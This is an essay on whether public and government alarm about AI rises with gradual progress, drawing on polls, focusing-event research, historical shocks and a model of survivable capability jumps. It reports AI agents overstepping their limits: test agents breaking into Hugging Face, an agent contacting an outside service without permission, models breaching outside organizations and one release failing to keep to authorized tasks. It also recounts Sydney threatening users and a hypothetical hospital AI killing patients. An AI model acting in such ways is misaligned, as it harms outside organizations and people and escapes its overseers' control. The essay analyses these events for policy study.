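Journalists were writing more about the dangers of AI long before chatbots became popular. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and paid online workers to label over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, but the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

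The rival view predicts a slow rise in worry alongside slow progress. However, the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of the three workers who read it saw the worry in it. Newspaper writers may also have been more worried than their readers.

### Polls that kept the same wording

Our World in Data points out that pollsters ask most questions about AI only once, so comparable long-run data is rare. A few American pollsters have repeated a question in the same words. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the longest series, on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March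 about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, and repeated the question that September for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2023) asked in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and has repeated the question several times since.

| Answer | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
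| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |

Concern rose by 14 points between Pew's 2022 survey, which took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and its 2023 survey, about eight months later. People reacted strongly to ChatGPT even though similar language models had existed for some time, probably because it was the first one many of them had tried.

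Concern in Pew's surveys then stopped rising. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, even though AI's time horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This looks like habituation, but Pew's question doesn't measure how worried people are. Someone who went from mildly uneasy in 2023 to frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

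The YouGov series contains the clearest sign of fading alarm. Concern that AI could cause human extinction was 46% just after an open letter called for a pause in AI development. It was slightly lower when YouGov (2023) asked again in November, and 36% a year after that, according to MarketingProfs. A ten-point drop is too large to be sampling error, and AI improved considerably during those twenty months. But YouGov (2025) found that concern rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, and that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly had grown from 34% to 47% in about six months.

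Other polls recorded growing worry in 2025 and early 2026, with no single event that obviously explains it. In Quinnipiac University (2026) surveys, the share of respondents who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. But YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, about the same as the previous September.

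Neither prediction fits these results for the whole period. Concern jumped in 2023, leveled off or fell for about a year and a half, then rose again on most measures. Habituation could explain the middle period, but if the public had permanently got used to AI, concern would not have risen again in 2025.

### Younger and older Americans

In Pew's surveys, the overall share of people more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but the shares within age groups have changed substantially. The table shows the share for each age group.

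| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were concerned fell in every survey after 2023, by 12 points in total. Over three years, about a fifth of the group turned 65 and people who had been in their late forties replaced them, but this would lower the share by less than three points, so many people in the group probably became less worried.

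Concern among the youngest adults has risen by 24 points since 2021, although generational amnesia would predict that they find AI the most normal, since they have lived with it for most of their adult lives. Gallup found a similar trend. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

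Worry about jobs is a likely reason. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. Repeated news about AI may increasingly alarm a person looking for a first job, while someone near retirement can more easily get used to it.

Familiarity does not seem to have calmed people much. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who called themselves knowledgeable about AI grew from 64% to 70% between 2024 and 2026, while attitudes toward AI worsened. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all Americans. This doesn't show that knowledge causes concern, since people who worry about AI may read more about it, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who know AI best have stopped fearing it.

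People can grow more worried about AI without closely following what it can do. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI was worse than people at driving fell by seven percentage points, at giving financial advice by six, and at giving medical advice by five. These changes are small given how much AI advanced in those three years. Yet in March 2026, 51% told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said it was developing more slowly. Many people seem to sense that AI is advancing quickly but have an outdated idea of what it can do.

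### Concern without priority

Far more Americans have said that AI worries them than have treated it as an urgent political problem. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Of these voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely than the rest to rank AI that high (roughly 7% compared with about 5%).

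One explanation is that many of these voters do not really hold the belief. People asked about an extreme and unfamiliar possibility have to give some answer, but they may not have thought about it before and may not act on it afterwards. YouGov's wording is also ambiguous, since someone can be "concerned" because extinction seems likely or because it would be terrible. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

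Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think instead that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the national right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Their survey offers some support for this view. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two where AI and automation have already gone furthest.

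Hardly anyone mentions AI when asked, without a list of options, to name the country's most important problem. Gallup (2026) groups such answers under the advancement of computers and technology, which 1% of people named in April and fewer than 0.5% named in each other month from January to July. Some people who fear losing work to AI may have answered "unemployment", but no more than 3% gave that answer in any month. Environment, pollution and climate change together never passed 1% either. People seldom name slow threats when they have to choose the single most important problem, so this question may miss moderate alarm.

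More people report concern about AI when pollsters ask about it directly. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, in a survey that ended on 4 October. That was slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work, but well below the 74% for fuel prices and 73% for the prices of food and consumer goods.

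### Data centers in the 2026 elections

American voters elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, a few months after the most serious AI incidents so far. Their main concerns were familiar. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

But AI did influence votes through its data centers. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, and large majorities opposed having one in their own community. Most of the opponents voted for Democrats, though most Republicans did not want a data center nearby either. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had made data centers central to their campaigns.

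Local opposition to data centers is good evidence that a gradual change can become a political issue without a shock. Companies built the centers over several years, and residents objected as the effects became visible. Earlier CBS polling linked the opposition mostly to the environment and resource use, so the opposition does not show that voters feared losing control of AI. However, people who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to be opposed. If enough communities refuse data centers, they could still slow AI development, much as the need to protect catalytic converters helped remove lead from petrol.

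### Support for slower development

Most Americans say they want AI regulated. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 survey, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the same survey, 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until the systems' safety could be evaluated, and another 47% said companies should slow down.

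Other polls also found majorities who were concerned about AI's pace or favored regulating it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation to encourage innovation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions, found that nearly three quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Because the questions differ, these figures can't show whether support has grown.

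The polls may also overstate how much people would give up, since pollsters didn't ask anyone to accept a lower income or lose a chatbot they rely on. Politicians have limited reason to compete over AI. The Los Angeles Times notes that few Americans thought either party was better at handling it, although 67% disapproved of President Trump's record on the issue. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. If the issue becomes more partisan, it may get more attention and become harder to legislate on.

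### ChatGPT, Sydney and the letters of 2023

Concern about particular AI events has only sometimes led to action. The next widely reported event after ChatGPT's release came in February 2023, when Microsoft gave some users a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users or declared its love for them. It urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days, then relaxed the limit as attention faded. The episode embarrassed the company but led to no new law.

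In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including some of the best-known researchers in the field, but no major developer paused. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

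Governments responded to this attention. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, and the following month Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The most durable law was the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The European Commission had proposed it a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, but legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT became popular.

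Lawmakers kept working on AI even as the public's fear of extinction declined. Stanford University's AI Index counted 131 AI-related laws in American states in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. It also found that mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries rose by about 21% over the same period. Many of the state laws dealt with deepfakes or other specific uses, so the count is weak evidence of concern about takeoff.

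### From Claude Mythos Preview to the White House accord

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. The public showed little sign of sharing the panic among people who watch METR's chart. Gallup's 1% for computers and technology came in April, but in a sample of about a thousand people, that differs from the other months by only a few answers. Pew's survey in late June found about as much concern as in 2023.

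In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

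Of the questions in these series, only Quinnipiac's on day-to-day harm was asked in the same words before and after the intrusion, and the answers hardly changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September. People may have shrugged off the attack, or they may have found it alarming but answered as before because an attack on an AI company affects few people's daily lives. In September, Quinnipiac also found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This figure is not comparable with the 43% who told YouGov in 2025 that they worried about AI ending the human race, because a system can "potentially threaten" survival without causing extinction.

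Industry figures reacted more strongly. Employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, but neither promise obliged the companies to slow down together.

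Later that month, after an agent in training contacted an outside service without permission, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests.

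On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The president called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it. He continued to oppose slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage.

Developers responded more strongly in 2026 than in 2023, when none would agree to a six-month pause, but the events were also much worse. Hundreds of agents attacking a company did far more harm than a chatbot that threatened users, so the larger reaction does not show that people had remained equally sensitive. The fairest test of habituation would compare similar incidents, such as those Anthropic reported in 2026. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests, and it reported another incident in September. Researchers could count the news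 stories, hearings and company pauses that followed each incident, adjusting for the harm it did.

### Inaction or delay

The American response to AI since 2022 looks more like alarm without binding action than like habituation. Most people say they are worried and want regulation, and several companies have restrained themselves for short periods, but the federal government has relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that the next president revoked. This description fits less well in Europe, which has a binding law, and in California and New York, which have passed laws requiring large developers to disclose safety information.

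It is too early to tell whether the federal government will act late or not at all. ChatGPT came out four years before the 2026 elections, and the Hugging Face intrusion happened less than four months before them. Four years after the Huizinge earthquake, the Dutch government had still not decided to end gas extraction in Groningen, but it did so less than two years later. The surveys show widespread concern about AI and high support for regulation, but few people yet treat AI as a priority. These results are consistent with pressure building as it did in the Netherlands, and equally consistent with people telling pollsters for decades that they are worried without demanding much.

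### Whether insiders and the public fear the same things

AI researchers remain alarmed about AI despite their long exposure to it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They were alarmed even though they expected AI to progress gradually from an assistant to an independent developer. One said he could not see past the point at which AI improves itself quickly, which he compared to an event horizon.

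The sample probably overstates how worried researchers are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops about it, and those who found the subject important were more likely to accept. Insiders also disagree. Academics in the study were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Participants were split on whether governments should set red lines, though almost all favored more transparency. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

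The public's worries differ from those of AI researchers. Americans told Gallup and Pew that they expected AI to take jobs, and in a Quinnipiac poll 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, compared with 33% about autonomous agents. In interviews with Field and colleagues, researchers most often raised the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Insiders may also have trouble convincing the public of the danger, since 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a chief executive's warnings about his own product may sound like advertising.

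Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If they are right, the public may see less of the progress that matters most. The rival view depends on people seeing that progress. Voters noticed data centers because companies built them near people's homes, but they know about GPT-6.1 Astra only because journalists reported that OpenAI had decided not to release it.

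## Whether a sudden jump in capability would lead to coordination

A sudden jump in AI capability could frighten the few people who test a new model while everyone else carries on. The argument about gradual progress works only if the alarm is widespread and leads developers and governments to hold back together. Some past shocks led to restraint, but others started a race or brought heavy spending and very little prevention.

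### Jumps and harmful events

Suppose that, based on the trend, we would expect the next AI model to do a week of expert work, and a company instead trains one that can do six months' worth. If the company keeps the model to itself, capability has jumped without visible harm, and perhaps a few hundred people know. Now suppose criminals use a two-year-old model to shut off a city's water. Everybody in the city notices, although AI capability has not jumped.

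Most people would learn of a jump in capability only through something more visible, such as a product they can try, a public demonstration, or an accident caused by the failure of safeguards designed for weaker systems. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many people who follow AI closely but hardly affected opinion polls. Research on how shocks change policy deals almost entirely with harmful events, so it is only indirect evidence about jumps.

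### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In the summer of 2026, researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) proposed eight criteria for whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. They applied seven of them to several possible events, including an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure. They left out the eighth, whether a policy is ready, because it depends little on the event.

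| Criterion | What it requires | How an attack on infrastructure would do |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now | Well. Hackers have disrupted power grids and a pipeline without AI, and AI agents have since done most of the work in other intrusions |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger danger | Probably well, since today's agents are already useful to attackers |
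| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Well, if a service that people rely on stops |
| Sudden | The event or its effects come within a short time | Doubtful, if attacks become more frequent and severe little by little |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people thought plausible | Doubtful, after years of warnings, films and earlier attacks |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played an important part | Fairly well, since agents work at a speed that investigators can recognize |
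| Produces backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful, because they may want AI for defense or blame the attackers |
| Available response | A workable policy exists and has influential supporters | Depends on preparation |

The impression a cyberattack makes depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on how much technical skill it took. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021, a ransomware attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led the company to shut down its pipeline. Drivers queued for gasoline and the White House got involved, even though the attackers had never accessed the pipeline's controls.

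Backlash is the hardest criterion to meet. After the Colonial attack, the American government required pipeline operators to report intrusions and improve their defenses. This was sensible, but it didn't restrain the people who make hacking tools. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025 when it reported that attackers had used its Claude model for a largely automated hacking campaign. It argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defense. If a hostile country attacked during a wider conflict, people would probably be angry at that country and want better AI of their own.

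The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, so governments should act without waiting for one. They reach this conclusion partly because they set a demanding standard, counting a response as adequate only if it helps prevent superintelligence. Compulsory security tests for AI agents, introduced after an attack, would not meet that standard, but they might satisfy someone who thinks developers can make advanced AI safe.

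Even if each of several events could fail, at least one may succeed. Suppose an event has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the seven criteria other than likelihood. Its chance of meeting all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. With five such events, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69%. The 80% is only illustrative, and the events would not really be independent. If people got used to each attack, later ones would seem less sudden and less unexpected, so the chance of at least one success would be lower.

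### What focusing events change

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated their area of policy. Interest groups often mobilized afterward, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it. An AI accident would probably lead to the same dispute, with campaigners calling it typical of AI and the company calling it an isolated fault.

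Birkland also defined the term more strictly. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He added "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. A jump in capability could meet the definition without hurting anyone if it revealed possible future harm. But if a company kept its new model secret for months, officials and the public would probably not learn of the jump at the same time.

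Attention often fails to change policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) contrasts several American cases. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, changed aviation security worldwide. School shootings also receive intense attention but seldom lead to new laws, because groups that already disagree use each one to promote their own account of the problem.

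A government can pass a new law without having learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters only give existing programs more money. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which opportunities for change tended to follow repeated experience with the same problem rather than single events. If that holds for AI, a series of moderate incidents could lead to more coordination than one sudden jump in capability. However, people would respond less as they got used to the incidents, so the incidents would have to be harmful enough to keep their attention.

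### Four shocks with different results

Sputnik, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and COVID-19 all received enormous attention, but governments responded to them in very different ways.

| Shock | Direct harm | Main measures | Broad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik 1, October 4, 1957 | None | A new military research agency, NASA and a law funding education, all in 1958 | Faster development |
| Three Mile Island, March 28, 1979 | No immediate deaths | A pause in licensing new reactors, better operator training and control rooms, and an industry safety body founded in December 1979 | Stricter rules |
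| Chernobyl, April 26, 1986 | About 30 deaths within months, and later cancers | Two international conventions in September 1986, changes to Soviet reactors, and a 1987 vote in Italy that led it to close its plants | Some restraint and limited international cooperation |
| COVID-19, from December 2019 | An estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths | Lockdowns, vaccines and economic relief, then a World Health Organization agreement in May 2025 | Large emergency response, much less prevention |

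Sputnik is the closest of the four to a jump in AI capability, because it harmed no one but showed what a rival could do. Most Americans already knew vaguely that the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and had tested a long-range missile that August, but they were not deeply worried. A satellite overhead made the same facts much more alarming. Within two years, the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, had tripled. Americans feared that the Soviet Union would use rockets against them, so they wanted better rockets of their own.

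Nuclear accidents had nearly the opposite effect because the danger came from reactors, including a country's own. But Three Mile Island only partly explains the decline of nuclear construction in the United States. Utilities had ordered very few reactors since 1975, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident made restraint easier in an industry that was already shrinking, whereas AI companies are expanding rapidly.

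Chernobyl is the best precedent for cooperation between rivals. The Soviet government publicly admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. In September 1986, five months after the explosion, countries on both sides of the Cold War adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another deal with them. They moved this fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. However, the conventions did not limit reactors. Italy gave up nuclear power, but France continued to expand it.

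COVID-19 did far more harm than the other three put together. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times from 1995 to 2020, and found that COVID-19 increased them much more than SARS, Ebola or earlier influenza outbreaks did. Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March 6 and August 14, 2020, the first just two days after it was introduced. The laws provided over $2 trillion for economic relief, as well as tests, health care and sick pay, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic.

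DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event. It was harmful and fairly rare, but it spread worldwide over weeks, and American health officials began to respond before most of the public had heard of it. The emergency also took up the time Congress would have needed to learn from it. Members worked mostly from home between March and June, and their few votes dealt only with the pandemic. A destructive AI incident might similarly keep governments busy with the damage while companies continued to develop more capable systems.

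Their study ends in 2020, and governments have since done somewhat more. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left rules on sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines to a later annex. That same month, President Trump restricted federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Both came more than five years after the outbreak began, which would be a very long delay for AI.

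### Lessons from COVID-19 for a gradual takeoff

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna questions whether a gradual takeoff would be safer. People expect slow progress to let society learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. She argues that governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them.

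Some of the lessons health officials had learned from earlier epidemics such as SARS did not apply to COVID-19, because people without symptoms could spread it. Western governments had at least a month to stockpile protective equipment and prepare tests while the virus spread in China, and most did neither. As late as March 2020, many people still compared it to flu. People risked looking hysterical if they called for early action, and dismissing the danger could pass for caution. Krakovna expects the same with AI and doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

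She was a little more hopeful when she reviewed the essay later. Governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which suggested they could get better at handling familiar warnings. Limited AI disasters might give them similar practice. But Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid canceling Christmas, even though officials knew early lockdowns worked better.

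One reader objected that the pandemic looked more like a sharp takeoff, because the virus was unknown until the end of 2019 and then changed life everywhere within months. In a gradual takeoff, the reader argued, AI would already be doing much of the world's work, so its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna replied that the months after the outbreak resembled a takeoff lasting months, but the poor preparation beforehand, despite repeated epidemics and warnings, was the better comparison for a slow takeoff. She added that people whose household robots were harmless might conclude that fears about AI were exaggerated.

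If the objection is right, COVID-19 is evidence about sudden shocks, and it is not encouraging. Alarm led governments to impose lockdowns within weeks and at about the same time, but they cooperated much less. By late April 2020, about 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical supplies, and richer countries later bought most of the early vaccines.

Another critic noted that most institutions took about two months to respond, which was too slow for the virus but would be quick enough if the takeoff lasted years. Even if the danger doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 in two months. But governments had closed schools and borders in emergencies before the pandemic, whereas nobody has yet shown how to slow AI development across several countries, so agreeing on a response to AI could take much longer.

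### Warning shots as interpretations

The essayist Gwern has a more basic objection to waiting for a warning shot. He argues that an event is only a warning shot to someone who has already concluded that it warns of something worse. Because the event did little or no harm, another person can just as reasonably call it a minor bug that engineers have fixed. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot is therefore promising only to worry once something convinces them.

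Early attempts by an AI to deceive or threaten people will probably look clumsy and may even be funny. Gwern compares them to a small child's threats, which adults laugh at because the child can do little harm and will almost certainly grow up to be a decent person. Nobody has similar grounds for confidence in AI. Many users treated Sydney, the Bing chatbot, as a joke, and Gwern thinks this made later, similar incidents harder to take seriously.

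The experiments on near misses support Gwern's point, since people tended to treat an escape from harm as a success. People had to interpret even Sputnik. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, the US Navy's head of research, called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but most Americans rejected his view, so an event open to two interpretations can still alarm a country. Gwern has shown that people always have to interpret a warning shot, but not that they will always choose the reassuring interpretation.

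Larger disasters can be ambiguous too. The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. In this scenario, one hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people ask whether the patients should have been on life support.

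She concludes that a disaster persuades only people who already have some idea of what it would mean. ChatGPT alarmed her enough to change careers because she knew the linguistic theories it seemed to contradict. She therefore thinks campaigners should explain the risks now instead of hoping for a disaster, which she also considers callous. Her hospital scenario shows why an early, trusted explanation matters, but it is invented, and real investigators might find the pattern quickly, especially if the same company supplied every hospital.

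A critic of her essay thinks accidents are most useful to engineers. Investigators take a crashed airliner apart to find out what failed, and manufacturers change their designs even if the public was never alarmed. AI incidents could be useful in the same way if developers preserve the records and let outsiders study them. This would help more with problems that recur in later systems than with dangers that appear only once an AI can hide them.

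### Preparing a response in advance

If the same event could lead to restraint, a race or nothing, people who prepare for it may be able to influence which of these happens. They would need to decide which events count as warnings, who would investigate them, and what developers would have to stop doing during the investigation. A government could also give investigators the right to see a model's records, so they could establish within days whether AI had caused an accident. Deciding early partly answers Gwern's objection, because people would have to commit before they knew whose product had failed.

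The guidelines behind the Chernobyl conventions show how much existing drafts can help. A comparable first step for AI would be an agreement to report dangerous incidents that could affect other countries. Rivals could accept this without trusting each other to stop development, and it would help them learn of a danger at about the same time.

However, advocates of faster development can prepare too. American officials were already working on proposals for federal support of education before Sputnik, and the launch gave them the opportunity they needed. A company with a finished plan for AI-based cyber defense could benefit more from the first major cyberattack than campaigners who want development to slow down but have no specific plan. Governments under pressure often choose an option that is ready and painless, and buying more AI will usually be easier than restraining it.

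Preparing for warning shots also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may be tempted to present an ambiguous test result as the expected warning, and if the result turns out to be harmless, fewer people will believe the next warning. Publishing the criteria for a warning shot in advance and having investigators with no stake in the result apply them would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

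### When a jump favors restraint

Whether rivals hold back after a jump depends on what each thinks it would lose by doing so. Consider a country that would rather see both sides stop than race ahead alone. Let B be the benefit to it of holding back if its rival also does, and S the loss it suffers by holding back if its rival does not. If q is the probability that the rival will hold back, the country gains on average by holding back only if

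q > S / (B + S).

With B = 1 and S = 3, the country will hold back only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will too. If a jump shows that the new systems endanger whoever builds them, B might rise to 6, and the country would need to be only a little over 33% confident. If the jump instead shows that the side with better AI could defeat the other, S might rise to 9, and the country would need to be more than 90% confident. In a prisoner's dilemma, the country would not hold back even if it were certain that its rival would.

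Sputnik made it riskier to fall behind, while Chernobyl made the danger of accidents more obvious to every country with reactors. A jump in AI capability is more likely to bring restraint if it resembles Chernobyl, for example if a developer loses control of its system and its rivals can see that the same could happen with theirs. A demonstration in which AI-written software let one drone defeat ten others would resemble Sputnik. Armies that saw it would want the software, and those without it would have the strongest reason to hurry.

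A single jump could easily do both. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into foreign military networks, governments would see that nobody could safely use such agents, and also how powerful they would be as weapons. Governments would be more likely to choose restraint if they could check whether their rivals had stopped, which raises q, and if they already had an agreement to adopt. Without these conditions, a jump in capability would probably frighten them into moving faster.

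## Whether a jump large enough to cause alarm could be survived

A jump in AI capability can lead to restraint only if people are still in control afterward. The last two steps of the argument about gradual progress therefore require a jump that is large enough to alarm people, too small to put AI beyond human control, and early enough to leave time to act. There appears to be no published estimate of the chance that a jump would meet all three conditions, but a simple model shows what that chance depends on.

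### A model of survivable jumps

Measure capability in doublings of AI's time horizon. Let J be the size of a jump, a the smallest jump that would alarm people, and M the margin, meaning the number of doublings left before people lose control. The chance that an alarming jump is survivable is

P(J < M | J ≥ a).

If M is no larger than a, this chance is zero, because any jump big enough to frighten people would also end their control.

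Suppose that a = 2, so only an increase of fourfold or more causes alarm. The chance of surviving such a jump depends on how rare very large jumps are. If jump sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, each extra doubling makes a jump about 2.7 times rarer, and the chance is 1 − e^−(M − a). If they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, which has a heavy tail, very large jumps are much more common, and the chance is 1 − a/M.

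| Margin before people lose control | Exponential jumps | Heavy-tailed jumps |
|---|---|---|
| M = 6 | 98% | 67% |
| M = 3 | 63% | 33% |

With a margin of six doublings, an alarming jump is unlikely to end human control if jump sizes follow the exponential distribution, but has a one-in-three chance of doing so if they follow the heavy-tailed one.

People also need time to respond. With M = 6 and J = 2, four doublings remain after the jump, which take 16 months at four months each. By comparison, 28 months passed between the ozone-hole paper and the signing of the Montreal Protocol. If a response takes D months and capability doubles every d months, people keep control only if J is less than M − D/d. A response that takes a year uses up three doublings, so a margin of six gives the same chances as a margin of three with an instant response. If the response takes 16 months or more, no alarming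 jump in this example is survivable.

Nobody knows the true values of a or M, and the time horizon is only a rough guide to danger. People who get used to AI progress may need a bigger shock to become alarmed, and raising a to 3 with M = 6 lowers the two chances to 95% and 50%. The model doesn't estimate the chance that an alarming jump will happen. It also assumes that alarm leads to restraint, which is doubtful, and it counts a jump as survivable even if the accidents it causes kill many people.

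Another omitted factor improves people's chances. A product such as ChatGPT can alarm people without a large advance in capability, so it uses up very little of the margin. A company that released a year of withheld progress at once could have the same effect. But a jump that a company keeps secret uses up the margin without alarming the public.

### Jumps in past technologies

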